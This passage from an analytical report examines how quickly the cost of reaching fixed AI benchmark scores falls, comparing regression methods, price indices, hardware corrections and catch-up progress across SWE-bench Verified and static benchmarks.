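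This assumes that the new points are as scattered as the old ones, cover the same dates and provide independent evidence. A second price for the same model adds less evidence than a new model, and several models from one developer may share the same techniques. Vals AI's archive has 80 priced results with mini-SWE-agent, close to 93, but keeping only frontier models would remove many of them.

A longer record would also narrow the interval. The uncertainty in a slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the dates, so 13 points spread over a period 2.8 times as long would narrow the interval as much as 100 points over the original period. The MIT price data cover 19 months, so the record would need to cover about four and a half years. The rate would have to stay about the same, and the benchmark would have to remain usable, for that long.

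### Choosing which models count

Restricting the sample to frontier models nearly tripled the MIT estimate, from 1.6 to 4.7. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. In January, model A scores 60% for $1.00. Later that year, model B scores 59% for $2.00 and model C scores 60% for $0.50. A regression on all three finds almost no change, because the later prices average $1.00 on a logarithmic scale. Restricting the sample to frontier models removes B, which scores lower and costs more than A, and the remaining two models show that the price halved.

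The filter usually keeps an overpriced model near the start of the record, because there are few earlier models to compare it with, but usually removes an equally overpriced model near the end, when there are many. This tilts the fitted line downwards, and the 90% interval doesn't account for it.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the frontier is more relevant because buyers who care about cost choose the cheapest model for a given performance. They also suggest that developers may have designed the other models for speed or other abilities. This supports using the frontier to estimate the lowest cost of a given score, but the frontier doesn't show how much better value the typical new model offers, so both samples are worth reporting. Chance also affects the frontier, because a model whose single run happened to be cheap is more likely to be on it, and testing more models tends to lower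 the cheapest result even if typical costs haven't changed.

### Separate regressions for score bands

Gundlach and colleagues also divided models into bands by score, kept the lowest-priced models in each band at each date, and fitted a separate trend to each band so that the rate could differ between low and high scores. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell much faster in the highest band than in the lowest. SWE-bench Verified had too few points for this method, because three equal bands would each have about four frontier points from which to estimate three regression coefficients.

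Bands also exclude cheaper models that score above them. Among the runs in Vals AI's archive that scored 75% to 80% in mini-SWE-agent, the cheapest cost $0.27 per task, compared with $0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 cost $0.01 but scored 88.8%, which puts it in a higher band. The price within the band therefore fell 2.9-fold, while the price of scoring at least 75% fell 77-fold. Someone who needs a score of 75% would accept a better and cheaper model, so the threshold method better measures what that score costs.

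Wide bands also group together models of different quality. If the scores of the cheap models in a 60% to 80% band gradually fall from 78% to 62%, part of the fall in price comes from the lower scores. Keeping the score in the equation, as Gundlach and colleagues did, reduces this problem but leaves less of the limited data in each band for estimating the price trend.

### Fitting a line to scattered prices

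Two other coding benchmarks show how much the fitting method can matter. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, for which a model writes code and revises it after feedback, with five calls in total. Aider Polyglot has 225 programming exercises in six languages. Both require much less independent work than SWE-bench Verified, but they have cost data for many models.

On WeirdML, GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task in June 2023. By 2025, Llama 3.3 70B matched GPT-4's score for $0.0014 per task, a fall of more than 400-fold. To find an overall rate, an analysis published in 2025 recorded the cheapest model each month at every 5% step in score from 5% to 55%. It then combined these price histories and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the cost. It used the same procedure for Aider, with scores up to 85%.

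| Fitting method | WeirdML halving time | WeirdML annual factor | Aider halving time | Aider annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise errors in cost | 2.37 months | 33 | 2.43 months | 31 |
| Allow errors in both | 1.99 months | 65 | 1.41 months | 365 |
| Minimise errors in date | 1.67 months | 146 | 1.03 months | 3,200 |

All three lines for a benchmark are fitted to the same points. Ordinary regression minimizes the vertical distances to the line, which treats the scatter as error in the cost. Inverse regression minimizes the horizontal distances, which treats the scatter as error in the date. Deming regression allows for both kinds of error and needs an assumption about their relative size.

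The three methods would agree if every point lay exactly on a line. The ordinary slope equals the inverse slope multiplied by *r*², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit to the other. From the halving times, *r*² is 1.67/2.37 = 0.70 for WeirdML and 1.03/2.43 = 0.42 for Aider. Aider's prices follow a straight line less closely, so its estimates differ more.

Converting halving times to annual factors magnifies the difference between them. A halving time of 2.43 months means about 4.9 halvings a year, and one of 1.03 months means about 11.7. The extra 6.7 halvings make the annual factor about 100 times as large.

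Ordinary regression is the natural choice for predicting what a score will cost at a future date, because the date is known and the cost is not. It gives a fall in cost by a factor of about 30 a year on both benchmarks. Inverse regression is better for predicting when the cost will reach a certain level. With either method, the Aider record covers only about a year and lacks many of the small models that could have reached its lower scores more cheaply.

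The rate is less certain than the similar results of about 30 suggest. One model can set the lowest price for several thresholds at once and keep it for months, so the fit has far less independent data than its number of points implies. The start of each price history also depends on the order of releases. OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini together. If o1-preview had come out even a day earlier, the price history for the 35% threshold on WeirdML would have begun with a huge drop. Monthly sampling reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

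The WeirdML costs also use prices from the summer of 2025, even for much older models. Companies that sell access to open-weight models may have charged more when those models were new, in which case the true fall would be steeper. Open-weight models had little influence on the lowest prices before 2025, so this probably affects only the last few months.

The MIT estimate also depends on the direction of the fit. Gundlach and colleagues also fitted the logit score as a function of date and price, to measure how much scores improve at a fixed cost. On the 13 frontier points, the logit score rose by 0.89 a year and by 0.73 for every tenfold increase in price. (The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but only base ten is consistent with its other results.) A year of progress therefore raised the score as much as increasing the price by a factor of about 17 (0.89/0.73 = 1.22 powers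 of ten). The direct regression on the same points gave a factor of 4.7.

For all 21 points, the reversed calculation gives a factor of about 30, while the direct regression gives 1.6, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 6.9. That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing between the two methods. The results can differ this much because date and score explain only 16% of the price variation in this sample. The direct regression, which predicts the price for a given score, gives the more cautious estimate, but it may understate the fall if scores are a noisy measure of what developers charge for.

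### A price index adjusted for quality

Statistical agencies have a similar problem with products such as computers, whose quality keeps improving. One solution is a hedonic index, which uses regression to estimate how prices change at constant quality. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 list prices and 4,605 benchmark scores to build such an index for text and code models sold by the token.

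Zhu first gave each model a single capability value, *θ*, based on its scores across 64 benchmarks. Zhu also estimated each benchmark's difficulty, *d*, and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, *a*. A model's expected logit score on a benchmark is *a*(*θ* − *d*). Few benchmarks cover both old and new models, so Zhu used ten that do, called anchors, to put all the models on one scale.

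The second step is the regression

log(price) = *α* + *βθ* + *δ*t + error,

where *α* sets the price level, *β* is the extra price of capability and *δ*t is a separate effect for each month. The change in *δ*t from one month to the next is the price change at constant capability. Zhu fitted the equation to 13 months of data at a time, so that the price of capability could change over the period, and joined the monthly changes into one index.

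The equation resembles the MIT regression but estimates a different quantity. It uses the price per token instead of the cost of a run, many benchmarks instead of one, and all the models on sale instead of only those at the frontier. From January 2025 to July 2026, the natural logarithm of the index fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). The price therefore fell by about 40% a year, a reduction factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4).

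Tracking each model's own price over the same period gives a fall of only 7% a year, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release better ones at similar prices. Half of the total fall in the index came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and nano did. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Because the index's yearly fall depends so much on two months, it is a poor basis for predicting the next year.

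An earlier version of the paper reported a faster fall of 0.73 a year because it included August 2026. Zhu had taken that month's prices from live web pages and all earlier ones from archived pages. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median price change was zero, so the apparent drop came from the change in source. The later version's data end in July.

Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability. This price fell by a factor of 1.6 a year for models above the median capability of January 2025, and by a factor of 2.3 for those above the 75th percentile. The number of models above the median threshold grew from 14 to 268 during the period, which gave buyers far more chances to find a cheap one.

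Weighting models by usage also changes the estimate. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a simpler version of the index fell by a factor of 7 a year with equal weights and by a factor of about 22 with weights proportional to tokens used. These models are a small and possibly unusual part of the market, but the comparison suggests that an unweighted index could understate the fall in what users pay.

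A lower price per token may not make a task cheaper if the model uses more tokens to complete it. Zhu therefore multiplied each price by the number of output tokens the model used on a fixed set of evaluations. Three versions of the resulting index changed by +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48 a year in logarithms, and all three intervals include zero. The data are insufficient to determine whether the price of a completed task rose or fell, and Zhu withdrew the per-task result reported in the paper's first version.

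The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months. The per-task data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in a study by Emberson and Roodman for Epoch AI. Zhu notes that they therefore can't be used to test that study's estimate that cost has fallen thirteenfold each year since 2023. The per-task index also leaves out input tokens, which make up most of a coding agent's bill.

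Zhu also tested how much the per-token result depends on possibly contaminated benchmarks. After allowing for capability, six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test behaved differently for models released in different years. This is what contamination would produce, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Removing the six anchors hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But it changed the estimated rate considerably:

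| Treatment of error in the capability values | Yearly fall in logarithms, all anchors | Yearly fall without the six anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu's main method | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Correction for measurement error | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No correction | 0.89 | 0.38 |

With the main method, removing the six anchors makes a difference small enough to be due to chance. Without any correction, removing them lowers the annual reduction factor from 2.4 to 1.5. The index values the improvement in models by multiplying their gain in capability by the price of capability. The gain is about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the anchors, but the typical price of one standard deviation is only about half as high without them, so the improvement is worth 0.46 a year instead of 0.96. Subtracting the annual rise of 0.07 in average list prices gives the rates in the table.

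The regression on SWE-bench Verified could have the same kind of error, because its estimate also depends on how much scores rose and how much more a higher score costs. Contamination could therefore distort the estimate even if the benchmark still ranked models sensibly.

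## Separating better algorithms from cheaper chips and lower margins

The cost of one attempt at a task is the product of four factors:

cost = tokens × operations per token × hardware cost per operation × markup.

The tokens are everything the model reads and writes during the attempt. The number of operations per token depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses to process each token. The hardware cost per operation covers the chips and their electricity. The markup is the seller's price divided by the cost of the computation, so at a markup of 1.5 the customer pays 50% more than that cost.

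Annual reduction factors multiply in the same way. Suppose that in one year the tokens per task fall by a factor of 2, the operations per token by 1.5, the hardware cost by 1.3 and the markup by 1.28. The cost then falls by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.28 ≈ 5, and the algorithmic part is 2 × 1.5 = 3. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add, algorithms account for ln(3)/ln(5), or 68%, of the fall.

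Using fewer tokens is algorithmic progress, whether the model finds the faulty file sooner or the harness stops resending old text. Using fewer operations per token also counts, and developers achieve this with smaller models of the same ability and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Caching is algorithmic progress too.

A lower markup is not algorithmic progress, but hardware cost per operation depends on both chip prices and software. Better scheduling reduces the time chips sit idle, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, makes each operation cheaper. In an early write-up of their MIT work, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues count both as algorithmic, although neither reduces the number of operations.

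The price per token that providers publish combines the last three factors.

### Fewer tokens at a higher price

The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can fall much faster than the cost. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini scored roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. It used about 43 million output tokens at a high reasoning setting. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million at a low setting. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but the cost fell only about threefold because OpenAI charged nearly three times as much per output token for GPT-5.2.

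These changes took eight months, which corresponds to annual factors of about 25 for tokens and 5 for cost. The algorithmic gain could be close to either one. If GPT-5.2 needs three times as many operations per token as o4-mini, computation fell about threefold. If it needs the same number and OpenAI only raised its markup, computation fell 8.6-fold. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of either model, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer.

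For a coding agent, the same comparison would also need input tokens, cache reads and the harness.

Epoch AI estimates that the overall cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, and describes several technical causes. Some reduce the number of tokens, as when Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Others make each token cheaper. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Providers can also compress the stored results of earlier computation so that long conversations use less memory.

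### Smaller models that learn from larger ones

Distillation reduces the number of operations per token. A developer has a strong model work through many problems, saves its reasoning and trains a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model may reach a similar score with far fewer parameters. The strong model has to exist first, which helps explain why reaching a given score is often expensive at first and much cheaper a few months later.

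On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest score band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that developers of the more capable models may have used distillation and mixture-of-experts designs more, but they didn't test this. The highest band also has the newest scores, and the first price for a new score is often unusually high.

Distillation counts as algorithmic progress under the usual broad definition, but benchmark results may exaggerate its value. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. A small coding model could match its teacher on SWE-bench Verified and still fail more often on an unfamiliar codebase. Epoch AI also expects a minimum size below which distillation can't give a model strong general agentic abilities. If so, costs will fall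 more slowly as developers approach that size.

### Open-weight prices as a guide to costs

Providers don't publish their markups, so it is hard to tell whether a proprietary model's price fell because its only seller accepted a smaller profit. Gundlach and colleagues limited this problem by using open-weight models, which any company with suitable chips can sell access to. A provider that charged far more than its costs would lose customers to a cheaper one, so prices should stay fairly close to costs.

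The team reran its regression on open-weight models only, then divided the resulting annual factor by 1.43, its estimate of yearly hardware improvement. The mathematics benchmark in the table, OTIS Mock AIME, consists of competition problems. "Frontier" means the sample includes only models on the price-performance frontier.

| Benchmark and sample | Points | Annual factor | After hardware correction | 90% interval after correction |
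|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, frontier, all licences | 53 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 to 8.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, frontier, open-weight | 35 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, every open-weight model | 72 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.43 to 1.7 |
| Mock AIME, frontier, all licences | 42 | 11.7 | 8.2 | 3.7 to 18.1 |
| Mock AIME, frontier, open-weight | 30 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 to 7.9 |
| Mock AIME, every open-weight model | 55 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.96 to 3.6 |
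| SWE-bench Verified, frontier, all licences | 13 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 0.48 to 22.5 |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude from the two frontier samples of open-weight models that algorithmic progress is around threefold a year. The estimate depends heavily on including only frontier models. With every open-weight model included, the corrected factor is 1.9 for mathematics and 0.85 for GPQA Diamond, where a factor below 1 would mean that the computation needed for a given score had slightly increased. The threefold rate therefore describes the best-value models, and the typical new open-weight model improved more slowly.

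As outside support, the team cites Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 at constant hardware. If that is the total gain over two years, as the dates suggest, efficiency improved only about 1.8-fold a year.

The ratio between the open-weight trend and the trend for all models should give some idea of how much markups fell. That ratio is about 1.15 a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on Mock AIME. But a provider charges the same price for a token whatever the question, so a change in markups should affect both benchmarks about equally. The gap suggests that the comparison also picks up other differences, such as faster improvement in mathematics among proprietary models. The gap could also be due to chance, given the wide intervals.

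More direct evidence of competition comes from models that scored 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond. In that range, prices dropped suddenly for proprietary models but not for open-weight ones. A technical advance that only the proprietary developers had could explain this, but the team considers competition more likely.

Open-weight providers' prices can also distort the comparison, because providers may sell below cost to win customers or charge a premium until rivals offer the same model. They also choose between low prices and fast responses, since handling many requests together lowers the cost of each but makes users wait longer. If the cheapest provider of a new model is slower than the cheapest provider of an old one was, some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from slower service. When a reader raised this, the team agreed that many providers probably set prices with fast responses in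 mind, but it hopes that taking the lowest price for every model keeps the comparison reasonably consistent.

### Why SWE-bench Verified has no such estimate

Epoch AI had run so few open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified that the team could apply the hardware correction only to the trend for all licences. The corrected factor of 3.3 a year is similar to the estimates for GPQA Diamond and mathematics, but unlike them it still includes any fall in markups. If markups fell by a factor of 1.15 or 2.5 a year, as the other two benchmarks might suggest, the algorithmic factor would be about 2.8 or 1.3. With all 21 price points instead of the 13 on the frontier, the hardware-corrected factor is only 1.1, with an interval of 0.26 to 4.8.

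A researcher could try to estimate the missing trend from the open-weight models in Vals AI's archive, but would need their token counts and the lowest provider prices at the time of each run.

### Correcting for cheaper hardware

The hardware correction rests on a 2024 analysis by Robi Rahman for Epoch AI. Gundlach and colleagues cite it as evidence that the cost of a fixed amount of computing performance falls by 30% a year, which means that performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1/0.7 = 1.43. But Rahman's title is *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which is a factor of 1.3 and a fall in cost of about 23%. Using 1.3 instead of 1.43 raises the open-weight estimates from 3.2 and 3.3 to 3.5 and 3.6.

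Newer data support a number close to the one the team used. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the amount buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after adjustment for inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without that adjustment it rose by 45% a year, which is the better figure to use with benchmark prices because they aren't adjusted for inflation either.

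Chip performance per dollar improved by 6% a year until mid-2024 and then by roughly 100% a year, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. The MIT price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, so they mostly cover the period of faster improvement.

| Hardware improvement | Factor | GPQA Diamond, open-weight frontier | SWE-bench Verified, frontier, all licences |
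|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year, taken as a fall in cost | 1.43 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 30% a year, taken as a rise in performance per dollar | 1.30 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Chips bought from 2023 to 2025, without inflation adjustment | 1.45 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Chips bought in 2025 compared with 2024 | 1.91 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The last row probably corrects too much, because providers also run chips they bought in earlier years. When chips are improving quickly, providers' average cost falls more slowly than the cost of a new chip, and it continues to fall after new chips stop improving. A more careful correction would use the age of the chips in service, or the price of renting them.

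The intervals in the MIT results also leave out uncertainty about the hardware factor, because the team divided both ends by the same 1.43. This hardly matters for SWE-bench Verified, where the ends of the interval already differ by a factor of 47. The choice of hardware correction is more noticeable for the open-weight frontier on GPQA Diamond, where the ends differ by a factor of only 4.4.

The team's early write-up avoided the correction by comparing prices collected mostly in May 2025 for open-weight models released at different times. Providers were running all the models on current hardware, so newer chips couldn't explain why a newer model was cheaper. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Gundlach and colleagues found that the lowest price per token fell by a factor of 7 to 28 per year, depending on the score band. A regression on a wider set of models gave a factor of 3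 to 4 per year.

These figures measure the price of a token and leave out how many tokens a model uses, which is all the FrontierMath counts measure. Input token prices also fell almost twice as fast as output token prices. A coding agent reads far more than it writes, mostly at cache prices, so an average that weights input over output three to one, like the team's main measure, may not match what an agent's tokens cost.

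### Hardware for long agent runs

All of these corrections assume that a chip with twice as many operations per second can do twice as much work. Epoch AI used the peak speeds on chip makers' specification sheets and warns that performance on real workloads can differ substantially. Such a difference is likely for coding agents.

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored results for the earlier text in the conversation from memory. Reading them can take longer than the arithmetic. The stored results also take up memory, so a chip with little of it can serve only a few long conversations at once. When the memory is full, the provider has to move some of the stored results elsewhere or recompute them later.

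SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, calls agent inference a "systems problem" for this reason. The provider has to send each conversation to a machine that already holds its earlier text, or move the stored results quickly between machines. The speed of the links between chips therefore affects how often an agent can use its cache. This matters much less for GPQA Diamond, because its questions are short and asked one at a time, with no earlier text to reuse.

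*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Li later combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown only 2.6-fold.

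Both totals grew partly because companies bought more chips, so neither is a hardware correction by itself, but dividing one by the other cancels out the number of chips. Per unit of computing capacity, the capacity to run agents rose by a factor of 4.6/2.6, or about 1.8. If the same ratio had held in 2024 and 2025, when operations per dollar rose about 1.45-fold a year, the hardware correction for agents would have been 1.45 × 1.8 = 2.6. The SWE-bench Verified factor of 4.7 would then leave only a factor of 1.8 for algorithms and markups together, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 12.

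This is only an illustration, because the index covers a later year and memory may have improved at a different rate before then. Part of the index's rise could come from better serving software, which counts as algorithmic progress. But the illustration suggests that correcting an agent's costs with operations per dollar could credit algorithms with gains that came from memory and faster links.

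Benchmarking hardware on real agent workloads could give a better correction. Artificial Analysis replays recorded runs of coding agents on a system to find how many agents the system can serve at once within set limits on speed and waiting time. It reports the result per megawatt. Dividing the number of agents by the system's cost would give the quantity needed for a cost trend. The model and serving software would have to stay the same across tests, or the result would again mix the effects of hardware and algorithms.

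### A price cut without a new model

OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna shows how hard it is to separate efficiency from markup. Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, was priced at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens in OpenAI's June announcement (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 30 July, announced cuts to $0.20 and $1.20. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page lists the new input price under the plain model name, gpt-5.6-luna.

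OpenAI attributes the lower prices to efficiency. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), an OpenAI engineering post from the previous day, describes optimizations to the models and to how OpenAI runs them. The price notice gives figures for two of these optimizations. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, rewrote low-level programs that run on the chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. It also ran experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

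If these two savings are separate and apply equally to Luna, they reduce its cost by a factor of 1.15/0.8, or about 1.4. That leaves a factor of about 3.5 of the fivefold cut unexplained. OpenAI may have made other savings that it didn't quantify, and the notice refers to years of improvements. But OpenAI left Sol's price unchanged and cut the price of Terra, the middle model, by only 20%. A general improvement in serving costs would not by itself produce such different cuts.

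Competition may also explain the price cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the cut came three weeks after launch, when cuts often take months, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI. Terra also launched at exactly half of Sol's price and Luna at exactly a fifth, which suggests that OpenAI chose the prices to fit a product range rather than calculating each one from its costs. Luna may have started with a high markup that OpenAI could afford to give up.

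OpenAI's notice also says that Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall. If that figure uses the new prices, Luna would have cost about 30% as much as those models the day before the cut, a fall of only 3.3-fold.

A researcher can measure how much price cuts on existing models affect the trend by estimating it twice, once with every model at its launch price and once with later price changes included. The difference can reflect more than lower markups, because a provider can improve its serving software after a launch and pass on the saving, as OpenAI says it did. Launch prices also include markups.

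### Training compute and catching up

Estimates based on training compute don't use prices, so markups and chip costs can't distort them. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year from 2012 to 2023. Their estimate is now mainly useful as history because it covers pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared.

A more recent estimate is much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. For each of a series of score levels, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that level by each date, and fits a line. At the median level, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average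 weighted subjectively towards levels with better data gives about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

The fitted factor varies widely between score levels. It is about 2 a year at one level and about 30,000 a year at another. The data for the higher figure start with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, according to the estimates. Algorithms didn't improve that much in a week. The two companies had made different choices, and the model that used more compute happened to come out first.

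Excluding Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which both used unusually high training compute for their ability, lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16. The two models therefore don't account for most of the result, contrary to one objection. Missing models may be a more serious problem. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier, but it isn't in the data because there is no good estimate of its training compute. If it used less than Grok 3, the data overstate both the compute first needed to reach that level and how steeply the requirement fell afterward.

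A small model distilled from a large one needs little training compute of its own, but it couldn't have existed without the large one, so it's unclear whether an estimate of algorithmic progress should include the large model's training compute. Leaving it out is reasonable for predicting how soon other developers will match an existing model, since they can already use the large model to train their own. But the estimate then can't show how much compute a developer would need to reach that level first.

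Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they trade training compute for inference compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, with about 11 times less training compute. But with reasoning turned on, it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At late-2025 prices, the newer model's output cost about $38, roughly 11 times the $3.40 for the older model's.

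The newer model needs roughly a third of the older one's computation, even though it uses seven times as many tokens. It uses about 3 billion parameters for each token and the older one uses 72 billion, so it needs about 24 times fewer operations per token. Its price per token was nevertheless 50% higher, so even for open-weight models, a change in price can be a poor guide to a change in computation. The price may be higher partly because a provider has to keep all 30 billion of the newer model's parameters in memory, although each token uses only a tenth of them.

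### Why followers improve faster than leaders

MIRI distinguishes catch-up algorithmic progress from algorithmic progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what an existing model can do, while frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to results that no model has achieved before.

Catching up is easier than being first. A follower knows the goal is achievable, can train on the leader's outputs, and can often read about the leader's methods or guess them from the product. The leader may also have used more compute than necessary because being first was worth more than being efficient, in which case the first follower to take more care gets credit for a large improvement.

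Progress at the frontier is also harder to measure. To measure how much algorithms have improved, researchers would need to know what the old ones could have done with today's compute, but nobody trained models with the old algorithms at that scale. Instead, researchers usually train a series of smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate. This works fairly well for predicting text but less well for abilities such as fixing bugs, which small models may lack altogether.

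The advantages of developers catching up to the frontier suggest that a rate of 16-fold or 60-fold a year would overstate how quickly the best models improve through algorithms alone. But catch-up progress may not always be faster than frontier progress. If extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, a modest algorithmic improvement there could be worth an enormous amount of compute.

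The falling cost of reaching a fixed SWE-bench Verified score also measures catch-up, in dollars of inference. Once one agent has reached 65%, other developers can distil it, copy its harness or train on similar tasks. A fast fall in this cost helps predict when an existing ability will become cheap, but it is much less useful for predicting when agents will be able to do work that none can do yet.

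The training estimates add little direct evidence about coding agents. The Intelligence Index covers much more than coding, so a model can reach a given level without being a good agent. The compute figures also mostly leave out post-training, in which developers teach a model to use tools and work through long tasks. Better post-training can raise an agent's score without increasing the recorded compute. None of the figures account for the harness or the number of steps an agent takes to fix a bug.

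## Comparing coding agents with static question benchmarks

Static benchmarks have a longer and fuller cost record than coding agents, but their rates apply to coding agents only if cost falls about as fast on both kinds of test. Published estimates for static benchmarks have cost falling by a factor of about five to hundreds a year, depending mostly on the method and the score. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is too uncertain to show how coding agents compare. Its 90% interval runs from a rise in cost to a fall by a factor of about 32 a year, which overlaps only the lower part of the static range.

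### Epoch AI's estimate of thirteenfold a year

*The plunging price of thought* (David Roodman and Luke Emberson, Epoch AI, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores at each date over about three years. It covers five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and a set of chess puzzles. Stewart reports that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost is measured per question, so it reflects both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses.

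Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize the results and show that the rate varies by subject and by how long ago a model first reached the score:

| Costs included | Fall per quarter | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 13 |
| Games | 39% to 43% | 7 to 10 |
| Mathematics | 50% to 52% | 16 to 19 |
| Scores that a model has just reached | 66% | 75 |
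| The same scores two years later | 32% | 4.7 |

How fast the cost of reaching a score falls depends most on how long ago a model first reached it. Suppose the annual rate of decline slows steadily, on a logarithmic scale, from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years. The cost then falls about 37-fold in the first year and about ninefold in the second. The cost of scoring 65% on SWE-bench Verified fell about 27-fold in the year from August 2025. Only one model in Vals AI's June 2025 test had reached 65%, so it is fairer to compare this fall with the 37-fold fall for a new score than with Epoch AI's average, which is half as fast. Allowing for rounding, the SWE-bench factor could be anywhere from 18 to 55, so the two rates are compatible.

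Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the rapid early fall in price comes from shrinking markups.

Their main example shows how much the estimate can depend on a single price. A model released on 31 January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. They call it o3, but that is o3-mini's release date. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July 2026. If the $0.0004 reflects the cut, the fall at Luna's launch price was only 145-fold, or about 28-fold a year.

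Costs didn't always fall smoothly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that FrontierMath costs changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A researcher who stopped collecting data just before the drop would have found almost no progress.

None of the five benchmarks involves working on a code repository, and Roodman and Bye don't explain why in their summary. Scarce data may be one reason, since the MIT team found far fewer usable runs for SWE-bench Verified than for GPQA Diamond.

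### The earlier range of 9 to 900

In a 2025 study of six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching a given model's score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Four of the benchmarks covered general knowledge, science and mathematics, and one used people's ratings of chatbot answers. The only coding benchmark was HumanEval, on which a model writes short Python functions from their descriptions. It is a static benchmark because the model writes each function in one go, without exploring a repository or running tests.

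For each benchmark, Epoch AI chose a reference model, such as GPT-4, and recorded each new lowest price among models that scored at least as well. It then fitted a line to the logarithm of these prices. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year.

On HumanEval, this method's estimate depends heavily on the first model in the record. GPT-4 scored 67% in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. Three months later, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71% at $3.25. Epoch AI's fitted prices fall about 37-fold a year for a score of 67%, but only about ninefold a year for 71%. The two trend lines share five models and differ mainly because only the 67% line includes GPT-4's high price.

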